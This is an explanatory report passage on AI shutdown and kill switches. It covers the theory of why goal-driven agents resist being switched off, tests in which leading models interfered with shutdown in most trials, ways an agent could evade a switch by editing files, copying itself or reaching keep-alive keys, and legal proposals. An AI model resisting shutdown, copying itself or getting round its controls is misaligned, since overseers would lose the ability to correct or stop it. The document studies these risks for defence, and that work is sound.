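One option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude. The electromagnetic pulse induces voltages in wires and circuits, up to 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long, which can destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The pulses would also damage the power grids that people need, and other nuclear states might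 mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable.

Another option is to shut down the internet. The largest network operators could make most of it unreachable if they stopped announcing the routes to their addresses, but many of them are outside the United States. Disabling the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, looks easier because nine of the twelve organisations that run its 13 root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of its records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting everything is not feasible because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 submarine cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups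 of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

None of these methods would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied. People would have to search for the copies without the internet, while hospitals, banks and emergency services struggled with the same outage.

The third option is to send other software after the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs. "Hunter/killer" programs would find the AI's copies and delete them. Vermeer considers such tools relatively more promising than the other two options, but highly speculative. A hunter/killer program might need so much independence to defeat the AI that people would lose control of it too. The vermin should ideally have a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it first.

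Vermeer concludes that countries should plan together before a crisis so that they could quickly carry out many local shutdowns instead of attempting a single global one. Local shutdowns are technically easy, and Vermeer told Hall that they could have been enough for the incidents so far. Vermeer is less confident that companies would use them, because a company that shuts down a system loses business and can fall behind its competitors.

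## Whether an AI would leave its own switch alone

An AI agent that can edit files, run commands and send messages may be able to use those abilities to keep people from stopping it. It could disable the shutdown program, copy itself to another server or persuade the person in charge to wait. Researchers have proposed several ways to make AI systems interruptible, so that they leave their shutdown controls alone, but each works only under conditions that a real system may not meet.

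### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid being stopped

A machine can resist being switched off without fearing death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the reason as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot's program always chooses whatever makes it most likely that a cup of coffee arrives. If the only risk is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, the program will disable the switch first, because that raises the chance of delivery from 90 to 100 percent. The same program would wreck the robot if that made delivery more likely.

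The problem arises only in a system that has information about its switch and some way to affect it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has neither, so people can turn it off whatever its goal is.

Some researchers argue that most possible goals would lead a capable system to avoid shutdown. For example, if a machine's goal randomly ranked shutdown and nine other lasting outcomes it could reach, shutdown would come first only one time in ten. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a 2026 critique of a well-known theorem of this kind, objects that knowing what holds for most goals is of little help in predicting how a particular agent will behave.

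In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes a similar objection to a version of the argument that treats every goal compatible with an AI's training as equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because the situation is new, and Thorstad argues that current AI models also apply what they have learned to new cases. An AI's goals may also include respecting people's wishes, which would count against disabling the switch. These objections weaken the claim that almost any AI would resist being shut down, but designers still have to give the AI a reason to accept it, because an ordinary task doesn't supply one.

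### The off-switch game

One reason an AI might leave its switch alone is that the person at the switch may know better. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the switch. It can also switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

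Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4, and switching the AI off is worth 0. The human knows which case applies and never makes a mistake.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | -10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

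Deferring is worth 4 more than acting at once, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its switch working, even though it thinks the action is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

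The result depends on the robot treating the human's decision as evidence. If the robot assumed that the human pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, which is less than acting at once.

### Human error and a machine that is certain

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 - e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

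0.6 × (1 - e) × 10 - 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 - 10e

If the human errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5, which is still more than the 2 from acting at once. The two options are equal at an error rate of 40%, and above that the robot does better by bypassing the human.

With these payoffs, the robot should defer only while the human's error rate is lower than the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 99 percent sure of its action would defer only to someone who errs less than once in a hundred decisions. A robot that is completely certain, rightly or wrongly, gains nothing from deferring even to a human who never errs, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch.

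Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also consider people who err mostly when little is at stake. Deferring to such people is safer than deferring to the human in the calculation above, who errs equally often whatever the stakes.

Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. A robot with no idea what people want can't pick a useful action to propose, and if it asks about everything, it saves its owner little work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore have to make the robot's uncertainty match how often it is wrong.

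The human is also the robot's only source of information in this game, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. If the robot could find out whether the action was good without asking the human, it might disable the switch, look up the answer and then decide. If it could do this without effort or error, the strategy would be worth 6, more than deferring to anyone who ever makes mistakes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the incentive to defer therefore depends on what else the AI can find out. An agent with access to the internet, or to its owner's email, has many other sources of information.

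*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to an AI that repeatedly chooses whether to act alone or ask. The AI's reason to ask comes from rewards it has learned, so it does not need built-in uncertainty about people's wishes, but designers have to get those rewards right.

### When the AI's model of people is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) objects that the off-switch game assumes too much about the AI's programming. The game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a broader approach in which an AI learns what people want from what they do. The AI's uncertainty protects people only if it covers whatever has gone wrong, and an AI with a programming error may be quite sure of a false conclusion.

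In Carey's example, an AI can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or -50. The person knows which and gives an order. But in one case out of ten, a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus sign belongs, so the AI calculates the risky action as worth 2 or 54. Both are higher than 1, so the faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the person orders. Five percent of all cases therefore end in a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases can't make up for this because none is worth more than 2.

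Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it, because the faulty AI calculates that continuing is better and continues. Carey then considers an AI whose program forces it to obey the command. The person can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it starts the risky one. This plan is worth 1 in the nine cases out of ten where the AI works properly and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average.

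Even that protection fails if the AI can reach its goal by a route where the command does not work. The faulty AI takes that route, and the average outcome is negative again.

Carey argues that a shutdown switch should not depend on the AI having an accurate picture of what people want, because people need the switch most when the AI's other safeguards have failed. Carey proposes a small, simple shutdown module that would override the rest of the system and whose code people could check rigorously. The AI should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not build one. A short program is much easier to check than an entire AI, but the check covers only the module and can't rule out that the AI has a way around it.

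### Learning without learning to avoid the switch

An AI that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without any information about the switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in. The robot gets nothing for those trips, so trips earn 0.5 on average and it learns to stay inside, although its owner wanted it to fetch boxes.

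Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do. It should learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They compare two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, which both keep a running estimate of how valuable each action is. Leaving out the usual discount for later rewards, the estimates move towards these values:

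Q-learning: reward now + value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward now + value of the next action actually taken

Suppose the robot has just gone outside. Its best next action is to carry in a box, which is worth 1, so Q-learning values the trip at 1 even if someone then shuts the robot down. Sarsa counts the forced shutdown as the robot's next action, so it values the trip at 0 when it rains and at 0.5 on average. The Sarsa robot eventually stays inside, while the Q-learning robot keeps going out.

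Sarsa needs only a small correction. After an interruption, it should use the action the robot would have chosen itself instead of the one forced on it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version is safely interruptible, and that even an idealised agent that can learn in a very wide range of environments can be made safely interruptible.

The proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so an interruption cannot succeed every time at first. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the chance that pressing the button has no effect at a given step falls slowly and is still about 7 percent after a million steps. Holding the button down for a few steps would almost always work, but a machine near people may need to stop sooner. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the chance of success can rise faster.

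*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) leaves open whether all learning methods can be made safely interruptible, and names policy search as a doubtful case. Policy search adjusts an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, and developers commonly use methods of this kind to train language models. When robots learn together, interrupting one changes the conditions in which the others learn, a problem that *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) examines.

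An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it also has no reason to prepare for a stop. If its owner switches it off at two every morning, it might leave a heavy box on the edge of a shelf when it stops. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Corrigibility and utility indifference

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible AI as one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it, which requires more than tolerating interruptions. The AI must let them alter it or turn it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it. Its makers must also be able to shut down any new programs or machines it builds.

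They look for a way to give an AI these properties through its utility function, the formula that scores outcomes and that the AI tries to maximise. The obvious method is to add a reward for shutting down when someone presses the button, but a reward that is too small or too large gives the AI a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose the AI expects to score 10 by working normally. If shutting down scores only 2, the AI gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down scores 20, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

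Penalizing an AI for deception or for blocking the button does not remove its incentive to avoid shutdown. The AI would still gain from finding a method that the penalties do not cover, and Soares and colleagues consider it dangerous to run a program that searches for one.

A technique called utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong developed, tries to make the two scores equal at all times. If nobody presses the button, the AI gets its normal score. If someone does, it gets a score for shutting down properly plus a correction:

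correction = expected normal score if nobody presses the button - expected shutdown score if someone does

If the AI expects 10 from normal work and 2 from shutdown, the correction is 8. If the value it expects from normal work rises to 50, the correction rises to 48. The AI therefore gains nothing by changing the chance of a press, and it still shuts down when a press comes. Soares and colleagues prove both results for a simple model with two actions and one observation, but they find two serious faults.

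The AI has no reason to keep its shutdown system working, because the correction compensates it as fully for a bad shutdown as for a good one. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machinery halt when someone presses the button takes even a little extra effort, the AI will not do it, however dangerous it would be for the machinery to keep running.

The AI can also gain by having the button pressed after bad news. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score if nobody presses the button becomes 10. The correction gives the AI the same 10 after tails, so it builds the arm. A more capable AI might do damage after every bad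 result to make people shut it down.

Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the expected score might fix the coin problem, but they see no easy fix for the neglected machinery. They also note that someone has to define what "shut down" means for an AI in the middle of a construction project. Stopping the cranes at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling everything safely could keep parts of the AI running for days. They concluded in 2015 that the problem was wide open.

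*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an AI a small set of separate scores, including one that penalises actions that permanently remove future options. The scores guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game where the human and the AI may each lack information. Goldstein and Robinson, in *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), suggest making shutdown the AI's final goal. If such an AI escaped human control and reached its own switch, it would turn itself off instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an AI might manipulate or threaten people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson consider the danger less serious.

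### Thornley's three theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley divides the shutdown problem into three demands: an AI should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems that show why these demands conflict. The theorems assume conditions that most capable agents would seem to meet, such as thinking at least one step ahead and having no circular preferences.

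According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press if it can do so without giving anything up, and one that prefers someone to press it will try to cause a press.

The second theorem shows how hard it is for an AI to have no preference about the button being pressed. Thornley imagines an AI that discovers facts and prefers finding more of them. It can find zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If it doesn't care whether it finds three facts in a short run or a long one, it will prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short one, and may resist shutdown to get the extra fact. It can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs, so in at least 30 it has a reason to prevent or cause the button press.

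Thornley's third theorem proves that a patient AI will in some cases accept a loss now to control whether someone presses the button later, and that the more patient it is, the larger the loss it will accept. A useful AI has to be patient enough to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. We therefore can't count on it to leave the button alone just because tampering takes time away from its work.

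Thorstad replies that these theorems leave out the request to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something it finds on a walk but still drop it when told to. Similarly, an AI that cares about people's wishes may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. An urgent request also suggests that continuing could be harmful, which may change what the AI expects to gain.

This reply relies on the same mechanism as the off-switch game, so it has the weakness Carey identified. It works for an AI that understands the request and gives it enough weight, but a switch also has to stop an AI that doesn't.

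### Incomplete preferences

Thornley's own solution is to give up completeness, the condition that an agent always either prefers one of two options or treats them as exactly equal. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) gives the example of someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. Adding chocolate chips improves the mint, but the person may still pick at random between it and pistachio. If so, they don't treat pistachio and plain mint as exactly equal, because they would then choose the improved mint over pistachio.

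Thornley wants AI systems to treat running times like those flavours. An agent would have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Thornley calls this rule "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST.

To show how the rule works, Thornley imagines a badly misaligned AI that cares only about making paperclips. People want to shut it down after its first step. If it resists, it would lose one paperclip but would probably get a second step.

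| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after one step | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) |
| Stops after two steps | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary AI compares the averages and resists. An AI that follows Thornley's rule compares the options separately for each running time. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if it stops after one step, and 3 instead of 2 if it stops after two. It does better by allowing shutdown in both cases, so it does not resist, even though its goal is still paperclips. The proposal is attractive mainly because people would not first have to teach the AI what they want.

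Developers train agents this way by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length and by hiding which lengths they chose before. The agents learn to vary the length at random. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested the method on simple agents that collect coins on a grid, and it worked well there. A follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applies the method to language models.

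One objection is that someone could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades, until it had paid for something it could have had for free. The agent might then complete its preferences to protect itself, and lose the property that made it safe. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this exploitation by making a plan and sticking to it, if developers can train it to do so.

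Thorstad objects that the rule makes agents less useful. In one grid game, an agent can move onto a button that extends the game and gives it time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to do this every time, but an agent trained to be neutral does it only some of the time, however many coins the extension would bring. Thorstad calls this a "safety tax" and doubts that developers should accept it without better evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown. The researchers who trained the agents acknowledge the loss.

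Thornley's guarantee also holds only if the agent loses something by resisting shutdown. In the table, it loses a paperclip. Carey had already described an AI that could gain slightly by taking apart its shutdown button and reusing the parts. Thornley's rule gives no protection in such a case, so designers would have to make sure that the AI never does worse by leaving the switch alone than by interfering with it. Thornley presents the proposal as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to make an AI do what people want and to make it averse to resisting shutdown.

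*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this idea with the off-switch game. It treats shutdown as a special case of an AI helping a person whose wishes it does not fully know.

### Tests on current models

In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Researchers disagree about whether this comes from a lasting tendency or from unclear instructions.

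Thorstad argues that unclear instructions explain why models resist shutdown, drawing on a study of 13 models by Schlatter and colleagues. The researchers gave the models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that a shutdown was coming. In the basic version, they did not tell the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of trials.

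An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction, its rate fell to 2 percent.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind went further, according to Thorstad, and eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining what the models had to do to comply. They got the same result when they told each model that it was being shut down so that a more capable system could replace it. A model that was trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after learning this, so the result suggests that these models were mainly trying to finish their task.

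Thorstad adds that the maths test involved no serious harm and only one kind of task, and that most of the 13 models gave little cause for concern. Thorstad mainly disputes the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because nobody could shut it down, and a single test is weak evidence for that argument. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test. Such tests should show whether the results hold for other tasks.

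Designers of ordinary kill switches should worry about much smaller failures. If a model resisted 2 percent of the time, a company that had to stop 10,000 agents would fail to stop about 200. People also give unclear instructions in emergencies and may not have time to explain their reasons. A model that finishes its task because it misunderstood the order does as much damage as one that resists for any other reason.

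Resistance also matters more as models become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that these two OpenAI models had compromised a hardened simulated company network, although the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

### Putting the switch out of the AI's reach

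Designers therefore cannot assume that a switch is safe if the AI's own computer or network can reach it. Even if Thorstad is right about the tests, the switch still has to work when the AI has misunderstood its instructions or has an undiscovered fault. None of the proposals for making an AI accept shutdown is backed by the kind of evidence engineers expect for a brake.

A shutdown program on the server where an agent runs is a poor last resort if the agent can edit files there. A control page is also a poor last resort if the agent can read the login for it. A robot needs an independent stop circuit for the same reason. In a data centre, the controls at each level of shutdown should have their own network and logins, and staff should be able to cut the power to the relevant servers by hand.

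A keep-alive signal needs the same separation. If the AI can reach the server that sends the signal, or copy the key that signs it, it can keep itself running after people have withdrawn permission. Engineers can check for such gaps by giving a tester the same access as the AI and asking them to disable the switch. They need to repeat the check whenever someone gives the AI a new tool or login.

A control on its own network takes longer to reach, and staff may rarely practise using it. Separating the control also does not stop copies that the AI has already placed elsewhere, or prevent the AI from misleading the people who decide whether to use the switch. Those people need records that the AI cannot alter, such as logs that go directly to a separate computer.

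## Who can press the switch and who may order a stop

Even a switch that the machine cannot interfere with needs a person to use it. People close to a machine can usually stop it fastest, but those further away can often stop many machines at once. They can therefore do more good in an emergency, and more harm by mistake or on purpose.

### From bystander to government

Six kinds of people or bodies might hold the power to stop a machine. The times in this table are rough.

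| Who | What they know | How fast they can act | How they could abuse the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | What is happening in front of them | Seconds, if there is a button | Pranks |
| Operator or supervisor | The machine's task and condition | Seconds to minutes | Stopping work in a dispute, or ignoring danger to meet a target |
| Owner | Who depends on the machine, but often not what it is doing now | Minutes to hours | Disabling a machine that a borrower or tenant needs |
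| Manufacturer or developer | The design, and faults across all its products | Minutes, once it is convinced | Putting pressure on customers |
| Police | The danger at the scene, but rarely how the machine works | Minutes, usually through a company | Stopping someone without legal grounds |
| Government | Reports from many companies, mostly second-hand | Hours to days | Punishing a critic or pressuring another country |

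A bystander may see the danger and still do nothing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, describes a death at Davis station near Boston. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes, though two cases are not enough to prove that the campaign made the difference.

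Making a button easy to find also invites pranks. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons for that reason, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. The British train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018. These caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each, which is tolerable for an alarm that may save a life.

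Where a sudden stop is dangerous, a bystander can raise the alarm and a trained person can decide whether to stop. If a passenger on a modern British train pulls the alarm between stations, the driver can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. California has a similar rule for oil refineries, where an abrupt shutdown can cause an explosion. Any employee may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

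A person who raises an alarm needs a response. In 2013, passengers on a London Underground train at Holland Park pulled the alarm when smoke filled a carriage. They saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

Governments are slower, but they can halt every machine of a type. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the model the next day, Europe on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Three days is quick for a regulator weighing evidence from another country. But an AI agent that acts every five seconds would take more than 50,000 actions in that time, so a government order can't replace a switch held by someone closer to the system.

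### How many keyholders have to agree

If one key is enough to stop a machine, a single thief or dishonest employee can stop it. Requiring several keyholders to agree makes both misuse and necessary stops harder.

Suppose there are five keyholders. Each is reachable in an emergency with probability 0.9. Each is compromised with probability 0.01, meaning that they are dishonest, are acting under threat or have lost their key to a thief. If all these chances are independent, the results are:

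| Keyholders who must agree | Chance that a stop is possible | Chance that misuse is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 4.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | About 1 in 20 million |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 1 in 10 billion |

If any one of five keyholders can trigger a stop, and each has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable, the chance that all five are unreachable is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If each also has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised and could misuse the switch is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent. Requiring all five to agree makes misuse almost impossible, but then one keyholder can prevent a stop by being unreachable, or by being compromised and refusing to approve it.

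Waiting for keyholders to agree also takes time. Suppose there are five, each takes ten minutes to respond on average, and each is equally likely to respond in the next minute, however long they have already taken. On average, the first responds after two minutes, the third after about eight and the last after about 23.

It is hard to make keyholders independent of each other. If all five use the same login system, and the chance of someone breaking into it is 1 in 1,000, the chance of misuse under the three-of-five rule is about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. Keyholders should therefore work for different organisations and keep their keys on different equipment. The machine also has to check who is giving the order. Perez cites an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed their display name to match the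 owner's.

### One person to stop, several to restart

The common rule is that one person can stop the machine but several are needed to restart it. Restarting takes more people because a wrongful restart can injure someone, which can't be undone. A wrongful stop usually wastes time and money, and the people authorized to restart the machine can limit that loss by doing so.

Any one of the five keyholders above could stop the machine, and any three could restart it. A thief with one key could cause a false stop but could not restart the machine after a genuine one. Aviation regulators follow much the same principle. The United States grounded the 737 MAX on early evidence, before anyone had established the cause. It did not allow flights again until November 2020, and then only for aircraft with the required corrections.

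The rule for restarting should also apply to anything that disables the switch. Someone can disable it quietly, for example by removing a keyholder from the list, lengthening the time limit of a keep-alive signal or installing software that ignores the stop command. The people who approve a restart also need a way to suspend a key used for a false stop, because its holder could otherwise stop the machine again a minute later.

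Letting one person stop the machine works badly where a false stop does serious harm. Suppose the probabilities above apply to one year, every compromised keyholder causes a false stop, and there is a 1 percent chance of a real emergency. Requiring two keyholders is then better than requiring one or three if a missed stop is between 12 and about 10,000 times as harmful as a false one. Above that range, requiring one is better, and below it, requiring three is. This calculation leaves out the delay added by requiring more people, which can change the answer. A robot gripping someone's arm needs a button that one person can press, but shutting down a model that hospitals use could reasonably require two people's approval.

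### Why people hesitate to press

People who have the authority to stop a machine often let it run. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that one reason is that emergency stops are expensive and restarting takes time. People may work around the machine's faults instead. For example, some truck drivers switch off their automatic brake assistant where cars join the motorway close in front of them, because it brakes when they don't want it to. They sometimes forget to switch it on again.

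Herrmann proposes controls for "intervening", which change or interrupt an automated process for a limited time and then let it resume. In the truck, a button would suspend the brake assistant for a set period, then the assistant would come back on by itself. Herrmann's argument is conceptual, with no measurements of how often people avoid a stop button. A pause with few consequences would plausibly make people act sooner, but a machine stopped because it is dangerous should stay stopped until someone approves a restart. A pause also usually relies on the machine's own computer, so the machine still needs an independent stop.

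Doubt can also keep people from ordering a stop. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators saw high-pressure alarms but blamed a familiar drainage problem. The real cause was a toxic chemical, and four workers died when it was released. People may not act even when the rule is clear. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3 percent of such cases, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites.

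Competition makes AI companies even more reluctant. Vermeer worries that a company will lose business by shutting down its system. Suppose, for example, that an alarm has a 5 percent chance of being genuine and a shutdown would cost the company $10 million. If the company ignores a genuine alarm, the damage is $1 billion, of which it has to pay a tenth. The company then expects to lose $5 million by carrying on and $10 million by stopping, so it carries on, even though the expected loss to society as a whole is $50 million.

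Making the company pay for all the damage would reverse its choice, if it could afford to pay. A rule that made every company stop after the same kind of alarm would ease the fear of losing customers to a rival. The decision could also be given to someone who does not lose money by stopping. Managers can also promise not to punish an employee who presses the button in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

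### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that stopping a system takes rules and institutions as well as a device, and asks four questions about any arrangement for doing so:

- Technical affordances: what can people stop, at what point, how quickly and with what side effects?
- Interruption authority: who may stop what, and under what conditions?
- Epistemic triggers: what evidence is enough to justify a stop?
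- Epistemic standing: whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or dispute a stop?

The answers get more complicated from one technology to the next:

| System | What people can stop | Who may stop it | Evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine at once | Anyone present | A danger that anyone can see | Anyone's |
| Chemical plant | The process, in a fixed order | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Readings beyond limits set in advance | Certified experts and officials |
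| Railway | One train, with effects on others | Passengers raise the alarm, while drivers and controllers check it | Signals and rules for each role | Passengers and staff |
| AI agent | One part of the system at a time | Several companies, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgement | Divided among developers, customers and users |

The US order of June 2026 that made Anthropic withdraw two models shows why all four questions matter. Anthropic had the technical means to cut off access, but the other three questions had no agreed answer. The Commerce Department used export-control powers because no American law deals with stopping an AI model. It cited a known way to bypass the models' safeguards but published no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow, that other public models could do much the same and that nobody had shown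 any harm. There was no procedure for deciding whose assessment should count. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method, and the models were back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez also examined reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Two AI models from rival companies classified each incident separately, and Perez settled disagreements using rules set in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents in the final analysis, 972 (80 percent) ended without anyone or anything stopping the system while it was doing harm.

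In the other 241 cases, companies withdrew their own systems 76 times, government agencies ordered a stop 58 times, and courts ordered one 41 times. Platforms or infrastructure companies cut off the system 34 times. A technical cut-off inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, accounted for the remaining 32.

Someone could have used an existing means of stopping the system in 340 of the 972 unstopped cases. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Technology was missing, however, in 30 of the 35 cases involving systems that acted on their own, such as vehicles, robots and software agents. Lawmakers therefore can't rely on new powers alone to make robots and agents stoppable.

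These figures are rough. The database records failures, so it may omit systems that were stopped before they did harm. The two models' answers on whether a stop was feasible matched in only about 60 percent of cases. Perez also classified harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, and classifying them as technical problems would make the legal share much smaller.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

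The U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) goes further towards a government-ordered stop than any other American bill. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it on 23 July 2026, with Nathaniel Moran as the only cosponsor. The draft text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

The bill covers companies that let others use an AI system through an online service or similar means. The system must have taken more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would update these definitions every year.

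A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down.

When writing the detailed rules, the secretary would have to consider milder steps too, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

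The secretary could order a company to act after deciding, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds of covered incident. In the first two, the AI interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system. In the third, it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

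The last category is very broad. An agent that cheats on a programming task is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, so a secretary could often find grounds to intervene, though the order must be proportionate. The bill allows the secretary to act only after an incident has occurred, even if there is evidence that one is about to happen.

The bill does not count incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that it was exempt, although the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. Congress could close this gap by stating that the exemption ends when a model reaches systems outside the test.

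After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The secretary must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means, and report to Congress. Few laws or proposals cover this final step.

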